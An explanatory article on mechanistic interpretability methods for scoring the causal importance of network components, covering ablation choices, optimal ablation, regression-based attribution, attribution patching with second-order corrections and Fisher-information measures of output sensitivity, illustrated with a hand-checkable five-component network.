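# Measuring the causal importance of internal network components by their effect on downstream computation

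## Components, interventions and the places where an effect can be measured

The causal importance of a component of a neural network is how much changing that component changes something later in the network's computation. Measures of it are a basic tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal parts of trained networks to work out how they produce their outputs. Researchers usually measure the effect on the network's final output, but they can also measure it on the value of another component partway through, which may give a different result for the same component. They have no standard measure for these internal effects.

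In neuroscience, a neuron's receptive field is the set of inputs that drive it, and its projective field is its effect on what comes after it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) applies both terms to artificial networks, arguing that an account of a component needs both. Importance, in the sense above, concerns only the projective field.

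### A network as a causal graph

A neural network is a sequence of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and passes it through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. A layer's weights form a table called the weight matrix. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

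These steps have the form of a structural causal model, the standard formal object in the study of cause and effect. Such a model has some variables that come from outside, some that arise inside, and a function for each inside variable that gives its value from its direct causes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) maps this onto a network: the input comes from outside, the activations and the output arise inside, and the functions are the equations of the layers. An arrow runs from one variable to another wherever the second one's equation contains the first. The result is the network's computation graph, which *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) notes is by definition the full causal graph from input to output.

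An intervention is a deliberate change to this model during one run. The usual notation, do(Z = z′), means replacing the equation for the variable Z with the constant z′ and computing everything after Z with its original equations. This removes the arrows into Z, because Z no longer depends on anything, but keeps the arrows out of it.

Someone who studies the weather or an economy has to infer the causal graph from limited data, but someone who studies a neural network does not. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model are already known, and that an experimenter can measure and set its variables with perfect precision. Researchers still lack an understanding of what so many equations do together.

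Knowing only that one component affects another does not help much either. According to *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, so a list of these links only reproduces the architecture. If effects cancel along the way, a link that the architecture suggests is absent. A useful measure of importance therefore has to give the size of an effect, which depends on several choices that the causal graph does not determine.

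### What counts as a component

A component is any internal piece that a researcher can change on its own. A neuron is one example, but Mueller and colleagues note that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also work with directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. Like a neuron, it has a value on every input.

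Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and writes to it by addition. What it writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Attention heads are units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, and their basic action is to move information from one token's residual stream to another's.

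Part of a weight matrix can also be a component. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, each the product of a vector that reads and a vector that writes. The weights are the same on every input, but many have no effect on a given input. A weight has no effect when the activations are zero along the direction it reads, or when it feeds a ReLU neuron whose activation is zero.

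### Four choices behind every score

Behind any importance score lie four choices: the component, the intervention, the inputs, and the place where the effect is read off. A general form for such scores, adapted from Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, is

importance of C = average over x and v of δ( R(x), R(x | do(C = v)) )

where C is the component, x an input, v the value that the intervention gives to C, R the quantity at the chosen place, and δ a measure of the difference between two values of R. Asiaee's point is that a score of this kind is an average over two populations, one of inputs and one of interventions, and means little until the researcher has declared both. Writing R and δ as separate symbols is a plain formalisation and comes from no source.

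The choice of component determines how fine-grained the measurement is. The output of an attention head has many dimensions and usually serves several functions, so a score for the whole head combines their effects.

The most common interventions are ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or another stand-in value, and patching, which gives the component the value it took on another input. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value significantly affects which components look influential. The severity of an intervention can also affect the result, as Asiaee's experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits shows. Asiaee compared the network with simplified versions of it by swapping hidden activations between the runs on two images in both the original and the simplified version, then counting how often the two gave the same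 prediction. One simplified version kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. Its predictions agreed with the original's 99 per cent of the time when each of the kept units had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, and 69 per cent of the time when the chance was 50 per cent. These figures describe a whole simplified model, but scores for single components are also averages over interventions.

A component's score depends on the inputs. For example, a component that helps a language model close brackets will score near zero on text without brackets. That score is correct for that text but doesn't measure the component's effect on other text.

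The last choice is the place. Most studies read the effect off the network's output, and the change they find there is an output effect. The output of a language model is a probability for each possible next token, so the researcher needs a way to compare two probability distributions. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P is the distribution before the intervention and Q the distribution after it,

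KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

with the sum running over all tokens i. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. The order matters. With two tokens, P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the divergence of Q from P is about 0.51 in natural logarithms, and with the roles exchanged it is about 0.37. Other studies use the logits, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, or simply ask whether the top prediction has changed. In Asiaee's experiment these measures gave similar results as long as the swaps were mild. At a 50 per cent chance of swapping, a score based on changed predictions came to 0.674 and one based on KL divergence to 0.578, and their confidence intervals did not overlap.

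The effect can also be measured before the output, at a reader, which is a component that takes part of its input from the changed one. A change in the activations of later components is a downstream effect, whether or not the output also changes. Mueller and colleagues include such effects in their definition of causal influence, which lets the measured quantity be the value of any intermediate variable. They cite ACDC, an automated search method by Conmy and colleagues, which first looks for components with a strong effect on the output, then for components with a strong effect on those, and so on back through the network. One reason to measure inside the network is that a head may contribute little to the output directly but still be critical because of its effect on a later head, as *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) describes.

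A change of task can raise a component's measured effect at one place in a network and lower it at another. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave language models three facts about which points in a small graph have arrows between them, then instructed them either to check whether a two-step path exists or to check a single arrow. Keeping the facts fixed, they shifted the output of an early attention head by the same amount under both instructions and recorded the response at later places. In the model Falcon-H1-1.5B, switching from the path instruction to the arrow instruction more than doubled the head's effect on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in the paper's standardised units, but reduced its effect on the residual stream further on from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

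Mohapatra and Bassett also compared these internal effects, which they call influence, with a component's importance for the answer. They measured importance by replacing the component's activation with its average and recording how much the correct answer's lead in logits shrank. In four models, the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance did. The difference ranged from about 30 degrees of rotation in Gemma-2-9B to less than one degree in Falcon-H1-7B. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one above because the two measures differ in both the intervention and the place where the effect is measured. In addition, a single site in the residual stream makes up nearly all of the importance pattern, so that pattern can rotate very little.

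### A network with five components

When two measures disagree in a model of that size, it is hard to tell which is wrong because nobody knows the right answer in advance. A network small enough to check by hand avoids this problem. The network below is an invented example that puts different situations side by side.

The input is a single number, x = 1. The first layer copies it into five components, a = b = c = d = e = x. The next layer computes four values from these: p = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), q = ReLU(c), r = ReLU(c) and s = ReLU(e). The output is y = p + q − r + s. All four values equal 1, so y = 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 2.

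| Component | Readers | Part of the output it feeds | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | p | + p | b can stand in for it |
| b | p | + p | a can stand in for it |
| c | q and r | + q − r | its two contributions cancel |
| d | none | none | no later component takes it in |
| e | s | + s | the ordinary case |

The value p equals a + b, capped at 1. At x = 1, either a or b alone is enough to bring p to 1, so they back each other up. This backup depends on the input. At x = 0.25, a + b is only 0.5, so p is 0.5 and a drop in either a or b lowers it.

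Geiger and colleagues define direct cause in a way that accounts for such backups. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first changes the second under at least one setting of all the other variables. Changing a from 1 to 0 has no effect on p when b is 1, but it changes p from 1 to 0 when b is 0, so a is a parent of p. By the same test, c is a parent of both q and r, and d is not a parent of any variable.

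Component e has one reader, which passes e's value on to the output. Any sensible measure should give e a clearly positive score and d a score of zero, even though d is as active as the other components at x = 1.

The remaining component, c, feeds into two later components, q and r, and both respond to it. But q and r are the same function of c, and the output adds q and subtracts r, so they cancel whatever value c takes. If the rest of the network computes as usual, an intervention on c can change q and r but never the output, which leaves open whether c matters.

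Someone auditing a model might want either answer. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that may refuse a user's request because of a concept of toxicity or because of a superficial cue, such as the mention of a demographic group. Suppose c carried the information about the group. If the auditor needs to know whether the group made any difference to the refusal, the right answer is that it made none, and a measure that gave c a high score would falsely indicate a cause.

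There is evidence that measures which ignore cancellation mislead in practice. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the signed contributions of individual components to the logit of the predicted token. Across eighteen models, the contributions against that token came to a median of seven times the net total. A count based on absolute sizes attributes a single prediction to between three thousand and two hundred thousand components, while a count based on the net total attributes it to dozens. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, eight components were enough to produce the same token with every other unit and attention channel at that position set to zero. Oskin concludes that only the net should count as explaining the prediction, but also finds that the remaining components are far from inactive. The parallel with c is loose, because in Oskin's totals different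 components cancel one another, whereas c's own effects cancel through its readers.

The opposite answer suits an auditor concerned with more than this refusal. Bushnaq and colleagues want to understand a network's mechanisms so that they can edit its parameters precisely and predict how it will behave on data unlike the data they studied. Both aims bear on c, because if the model's owner later edits or retrains it in a way that weakens r, the information about the group reaches the output through q. An audit that had scored c at zero would have given no warning of this.

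New inputs can have the same effect without any edit. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads in transformers clear the residual stream by writing the negative of what earlier layers put there, much as r cancels q. They add that this deletion may happen only in some cases. In the five-component network, the equations show that the cancellation holds for every input. An auditor who sees only a large model's outputs on a sample of inputs cannot tell whether a deletion always happens or only happened on the inputs in that sample.

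## Importance as the change in output when a component is removed

Most importance scores come from removing a component and measuring how much the network's output changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this quantity the ablation loss gap. With KL divergence as the loss, it is

Δ(C) = average over x and v of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x | do(C = v)) )

where f(x) is the network's output distribution on input x, and v is the value that replaces C's own. This is the general score defined earlier, with the output as the place and KL divergence as the measure of difference.

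Li and Janson compare the ablated network's output with the intact network's. Other studies measure each network's loss against the correct answer and take the difference. If a component pushes the network towards wrong answers, removing it lowers the loss, so the difference is negative, whereas KL divergence between the two networks' outputs counts any change as positive. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate important components, therefore uses two metrics. One rewards finding components that improve performance, and the other rewards finding any component with a strong effect.

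### What replaces the component

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, so the score covers everything the component contributed, including any part that is the same for every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average over prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt, and notes that zero ablation removes both. A head that adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt can therefore get a high score, even though it carries no information about the prompt. The later layers were trained on a stream that contains this vector, so removing it may give them inputs unlike any in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component.

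Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the output's deviation from that average, so the score measures how much the network depends on the component's variation from input to input. If the reference inputs are all prompts from a single task, the average also preserves whatever those prompts have in common. However, the average may be a value the component never takes. For example, if a component outputs −1 on half the inputs and 1 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 0, a value the later layers never received from it in training.

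Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the input rather than to the component itself. In causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, researchers add noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, such as the Eiffel Tower in "The Eiffel Tower is in", until the model no longer predicts "Paris". They then put back one component's value from the run without noise and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns, to test whether that value is enough to restore the answer.

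Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum. In the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, the neuron layers that alternate with attention, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They suspect that part of the gap arises because noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from GPT-2 small on indirect object identification (IOI), where the model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". One early attention head helps by marking the repeated name. Under noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared and its measured effect turned negative.

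Resample ablation removes a component's original activation by patching in its activation from another input. Researchers either draw that input at random or choose one that differs in a single respect, which makes it a counterfactual ablation. In the counterfactual case, the score measures how much of the difference between the two inputs passes through the component. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that depend on which person is named, but misses any that encode only that the answer is a country.

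Heimersheim and Nanda also stress that the direction of the swap matters. Moving a value from the altered input into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary, and the reverse tests whether it is sufficient. In the five-component network, setting a to its value from x = 0 during a run on x = 1 leaves the output at 2, because b is still 1. Setting a to its value from x = 1 during a run on x = 0 raises the output from 0 to 1.

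Each resampled value is one the component takes on natural inputs, but it may not fit with the rest of the network's activations. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show this with two neurons whose natural values fill a disc of radius r. If the first neuron's value comes from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r), the patched point is (r, r), which is outside the disc, at 1.41 times the radius from the centre. Such a departure is harmless if the next layer's weights cancel it. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, since the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the model's normal computation.

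A patched activation's distance from natural ones does not reliably separate these cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, all inactive on the test prompts, then ran 1.4 million interventions meant to switch the model's answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they used the distance to the nearest natural activation to identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. This measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

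In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their natural range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30 per cent on one task when the method searched for directions to patch after excluding those known to carry the answer. The check can miss unnatural combinations of individually normal values, so interventions may depend on unnatural activations even where the figures are low. Liu and Chen also studied interventions designed to change an answer, which may move activations further from their natural values than plain ablation does.

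### How much the choice of replacement matters

Zero and mean ablation are both still common in 2025 and 2026, often with one as the main method and the other as a check. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly uses zero ablation. Removing the five heads most important for a set of school mathematics problems lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of either figure. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) mainly uses mean ablation, with zero ablation as a harsher secondary test.

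Zero and mean ablation can give similar results simply because the mean is close to zero, so both insert almost the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the performance drops from the two methods and finds correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 in five model families, but only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Mean activations are close to zero in those five families, while GPT-2's are often well away from zero. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) ablates weights rather than activations, and likewise finds that replacing weights with their global mean gives almost the same result as zeroing them, because that mean is tiny compared with the weights.

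The value that replaces a component's output clearly affects importance rankings in GPT-2 small, which much of this research uses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the model's attention heads by single ablation and tests how well the ranking identifies heads that serve as backups on the IOI task. The ranking scores 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance. The top-ranked component can still be the same whichever replacement is used. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first MLP layer ranks first on factual recall whether activations are swapped, zeroed or averaged. This is a weak test of stability, because the layer strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task, as Zhang and Nanda note.

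### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's proposal is to choose the replacement that does the least damage. They want to know how well the network could have done without the component, which requires a replacement that carries no information about the current input. Zero, mean and random resample ablation all meet this condition, and Li and Janson call any such method a total ablation. Optimal ablation uses the constant

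v\* = the value of v that minimises the average over x of L( f(x | do(C = v)), f(x) )

where L is the loss, for example KL divergence.

Replacing a component can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes later components respond as they would to a different input or in ways they never did in training.

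Optimal ablation has the lowest expected loss of any total ablation. A total ablation draws its replacement independently of the input, so its expected loss is a weighted average of the losses from constant replacements. That average cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses, which comes from the optimal constant v\*. Li and Janson conclude that any excess over the optimal score comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant deletes just as much information.

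The five-component network illustrates this if x is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the loss is the squared change in the output.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (or b) | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Mean ablation sets a to 0.5. At x = 1 this has no effect, but at x = 0 it raises p from 0 to 0.5, as a larger input would. The score of 0.125 is entirely spoofing, because b can substitute for a on both inputs. The best constant is 0 for a but 0.5 for e. Setting e to 0 instead does twice the damage. Neither zero nor the mean is therefore the best constant for every component in this network.

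Li and Janson acknowledge that the optimal score may still reflect some spoofing, because every possible constant may convey some false information. A component that never varies scores zero, however much the network depends on it, because the best constant is the value it already has. If x = 1 were the only input, all five components would score zero.

In large models, Li and Janson find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the median component's optimal-ablation score was 11.1 per cent of its zero-ablation score, 17.7 per cent of its resample-ablation score and 33.0 per cent of its mean-ablation score. By their argument, about two thirds of a typical mean-ablation score measured spoofing. They also compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces the names in each sentence with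 other names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

The next test was circuit discovery, the search for a small set of connections that can perform a task while everything else is ablated. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, optimal ablation gave a loss 32 per cent lower than counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than resample ablation. Optimal ablation is guaranteed to give a lower loss than mean and resample ablation, so those two results are weak evidence that it finds the right components.

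The circuits that earlier researchers worked out by hand offer a better check. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made IOI circuit had a loss only 29 per cent lower, whereas under the other methods, automated search found smaller circuits with losses 84 to 85 per cent lower. If the hand-made circuit contains the important parts, as Li and Janson think, then optimal ablation gives a fairer measure of it.

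Causal tracing of factual recall in GPT-2 XL gives different results when an optimal constant replaces the noise. With the constant, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability of the right answer, whereas no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2 per cent with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7 per cent with the constant and 7.0 per cent with noise. The optimal constant thus concentrates the effect in fewer layers, but nobody has independently established which layers store the facts.

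The MIB benchmark includes a small trained model whose true IOI circuit is known. Using a gradient approximation to ablation, it scores how well each replacement identifies the connections in that circuit, where 1 is perfect. Mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73. On ordinary models counterfactual ablation did best, with an error of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2, against 0.29 for mean and 0.30 for optimal ablation. But the benchmark also uses counterfactual ablation to evaluate the circuits, which favours methods that search with it. Optimal ablation did no better than mean ablation in either comparison, but its constants were fitted separately from the circuit search to save computation, so the benchmark tested a simplified version of the method.

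The computation required is one obstacle to wider use of optimal ablation, which the same team found intractable as models grow. *Thinking Sparks!* leaves it to future work, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists it as an alternative but repeats its own experiments with mean ablation. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids searching for the best constant by approximating the loss with a quadratic curve, for which that constant has an exact formula. The constant is a weighted average of the component's activations, corrected by a term from the gradient. The loss that remains after the replacement is the component's importance score, and the method prunes the units with the lowest scores.

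### Removing several components at once

At x = 1, setting a single component of the small network to zero changes the output only if that component is e, so e scores 1 and a, b, c and d score 0. Setting a and b to zero together reduces p from 1 to 0 and the output from 2 to 1, so their joint score is 1. Their individual scores add up to 0 because each backs up the other when only one is removed.

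Large models can behave similarly. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* describes a set of heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The model retained 69.9 per cent of its accuracy when all the other heads were set to zero, but zeroing the set itself reduced accuracy by only 5.6 per cent. The paper gives two possible reasons, redundancy and the removal of heads that interfered with the task.

Component attribution by regression, or COAR, scores components by removing many at a time. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablate a random 5 or 10 per cent of a network's components, record the output for one example, and repeat this tens of thousands of times with different subsets. They then fit an additive model by linear regression,

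output ≈ w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over all components i left in place

and use the weight wᵢ as component i's score. Their components are groups of parameters, such as the filters of an image classifier, which they set to zero. (*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) also ablates parts of the weights, but only partially in many cases.) They note that zeroing does not truly remove a component, since it shifts later activations away from their usual distribution, and that their scores predict the effect of this shift.

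Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random subsets. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 22,720 filters, the predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.66 when 5 per cent of the filters were removed. Adding up single-ablation scores gave predictions with a correlation of 0.33. Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit a classifier of celebrity photographs. Removing 26 filters chosen by COAR raised accuracy on the group it had handled worst from 47 to 85 per cent, but lowered overall test accuracy by 5 per cent.

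The same regression can easily be worked out for the five-component network at x = 1 if each component is removed independently half of the time. This differs slightly from COAR, which removes a fixed fraction. With a present, p is always 1, but with a removed, p is 1 only if b is present, so it averages 0.5. The weight of a is the difference between these averages, 0.5, and b has the same weight. The weight of e is 1, and the weights of c and d are 0.

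| Removed | Actual fall in output | Sum of single scores | Fall predicted by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The regression correctly predicts the joint effect of removing a and b, but it splits that effect equally between them, so it overestimates the effect of removing either one alone. It also predicts an output of 2.25 for the intact network instead of 2. No additive model can match every case, because the effect of removing a depends on whether b is present.

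The weights of a and b also depend on how many components are missing. If each component is removed with probability α, the weight of a is α, because b is also missing that often. When α is 5 per cent, the weight is only 0.05, close to the single-ablation score of 0, and three components that could all replace one another would each get α², or 0.0025. A higher removal rate makes backups easier to detect, but it means measuring them in a more heavily damaged network.

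Changing the rate makes no difference to c. Because its two contributions always cancel, it gets the same score as d.

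## Importance as local sensitivity of the output

Ablating or patching components one at a time takes at least one run of the network for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which is too many to test one by one. It takes less compute to measure how fast the output starts to change as a component's value changes, because researchers can compute this rate for all components at once.

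### Gradient times change

The rate is the gradient of the output with respect to the component, with everything after the component free to respond. Attribution patching multiplies it by the change that patching would make:

estimated effect of patching C = ( C(x′) − C(x) ) · ∂M/∂C

Here C(x) and C(x′) are the component's values on two inputs, x and x′, and M is a number computed from the output, such as the difference between two logits. The gradient is taken at C(x). The estimate is exact if M changes linearly as C moves from C(x) to C(x′).

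Estimating the effect of every component on a pair of inputs takes two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients in training. Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then patch the top-ranked ones to measure their real effects. This catches overestimates, but a component with a large real effect and a low estimate may never be patched.

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses, one of which is saturation. An attention head compares a query vector from one token with key vectors from others and turns the results into attention weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is near 0 or 1, the function that produces it is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero even if patching the query or key would change the weight a lot. To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the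 network.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its effect through later components. When the two nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small. To counter this, the estimate is repeated with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, and the absolute values of the results are averaged.

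The accuracy of attribution patching depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with real patching in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the effects from the two methods were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089). Attribution patching predicted that directional perturbations would have the largest positive effect of any perturbation type, but real patching showed a negative effect.

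### Second-order terms

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, break down the error of attribution patching. If patching changes C by δ, the real effect is

M(C + δ) − M(C) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as C moves. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang compute the second with one more backward pass and divide its size by that of the first to get a reliability score. A score near 0 supports the linear estimate, and a score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

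Most of this curvature comes from the network after the component. Across three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. This suggests that the attention remedy above is limited, because it recomputes only the first step after the query or key. However, in Kramár and colleagues' test on Pythia-12B, that remedy produced most of the improvement for attention components.

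A single second-order correction can overshoot when δ is large. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal steps and correct at each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². With five steps, they reduced the error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82 per cent. In a restricted setting, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that computing the gradient at the starting point gives about twice the error of computing it halfway along the change, with the opposite sign.

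Second-order terms have a longer history in pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller. In 1990 Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced a pruning method called Optimal Brain Damage. At the end of training the loss is close to a minimum, so its average gradient is close to zero, and gradient times change would score almost every weight at zero. The curvature is then the leading term. If interactions between weights are ignored, setting a weight w to zero raises the loss by about

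saliency of w = ½ · h · w²

where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to w. A small weight can therefore have a high saliency if the loss curves steeply along it. Because the formula leaves out interactions, it can miss two weights that back each other up, as single ablation does.

### How far a small step changes the output distribution

M is a single number whose definition the researcher chooses. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after an intervention, but its gradient at the starting point is always zero because the two distributions are identical there and the divergence cannot fall below zero. Its leading term is therefore quadratic.

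Suppose an intervention moves a layer's activation h by αv, where v is a direction and α the size of the step. To first order, the logits change by αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every logit with respect to every coordinate of h. If p is the original output distribution, a small change Δz in the logits produces a KL divergence of about ½ ΔzᵀFΔz, where F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Fisher information matrix. Substituting αJv for Δz gives

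KL( p ‖ p after the step ) ≈ (α²/2) vᵀGv, with G = JᵀFJ

The matrix G is the Fisher information pulled back to the layer. It measures a step in activation space by how much the step changes the output.

ΔzᵀFΔz is the variance of Δz under p, which is the average of Δz² minus the square of the average of Δz. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes the leading term of the KL divergence as half the variance of the change in logits. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero variance and leaves every probability unchanged. Changing only the logit of a very unlikely token gives little variance.

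For example, suppose two tokens each have probability 0.5 and a step raises the first one's logit by 0.2. The variance is 0.01, so the formula gives 0.005, and the exact divergence is 0.00499. If the logit rises by 2, the formula gives 0.5 and the exact value is 0.43. If it rises by 8, the formula gives 8 and the exact value is 3.3. The formula overestimates large changes in this example, but *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* notes that neither quantity is an upper bound on the other in general.

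Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested the formula with small steps in 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

Picozzi also gives a reason to prefer G to ordinary distance between activations. If someone stretches or mixes the coordinates of a hidden layer and adjusts the next layer's weights to compensate, the network's outputs stay the same. The distances between activations change, but the value of vᵀGv for a given step does not. *FishBack* (2026) uses G in steering, where researchers add a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The aim is to find a vector that changes one concept without changing unrelated predictions.

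### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Some directions in activation space reliably indicate that a concept is present in a text but have little effect when researchers steer with them. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain the difference by splitting a direction's effect into three factors. Let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. To first order, a step v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by

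σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

where the standard deviations σ and the correlation are weighted by p. The factor σ(Jv) is the capacity of v, which equals √(vᵀGv), and it measures how strongly the output as a whole responds. Responsiveness, σ(r), depends only on the probability P that the concept's tokens already have. Since r contains only zeros and ones, it equals √(P(1 − P)), which is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment, the correlation, measures whether the logits that rise are those of the concept's tokens.

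The experiments cover 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1-mini completed each of 304 sentence openings once neutrally and once for each concept. Shafran and Geva took activations from five depths in each of the four models.

To test whether capacity predicts the size of the output change, they moved activations along 64 random directions with 14 step sizes from 0.3 to 128. Predicted and observed KL divergence agreed closely in all four models. They show this agreement in plots but give no coefficient, so it is hard to compare with Picozzi's ratios.

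Capacity was concentrated in a few directions. Shafran and Geva calculate an effective number of directions from the eigenvalues λ of G, as (Σλ)² / Σλ². This number equals n when the output is equally sensitive to n directions and insensitive to the rest. The median ranged from 23.3 in Qwen to 47.2 in Llama, or 0.7 to 1.2 per cent of the residual stream's dimensions. These directions vary with the context.

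Shafran and Geva then compared three kinds of direction, all scaled to length 1. A difference-of-means direction runs from the average activation on neutral text to the average on text that expresses the concept. A probe direction is the weight vector of a linear classifier trained to tell the two kinds of text apart. The third kind is random. They report that difference-of-means directions had 90.4 per cent more capacity than random ones and 26.4 per cent more than probe directions, and that probe directions had 37.6 per cent more than random ones.

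These percentages cannot all come from the same three averages. If they did, difference-of-means directions would have a 38 per cent advantage over probes (1.904 / 1.376 = 1.38), not 26 per cent. Shafran and Geva do not explain how they pooled the results over models, layers and concepts. They may have computed a separate median for each comparison, in which case dividing one ratio by another need not give the third. All three figures support the same ranking, but the size of each gap is uncertain.

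Even the difference-of-means directions are far from the most sensitive ones. They have 1.9 times the capacity of a random direction. If about 1 per cent of the dimensions account for most of the sensitivity, the most sensitive direction in a given context has roughly ten times the capacity of a random one.

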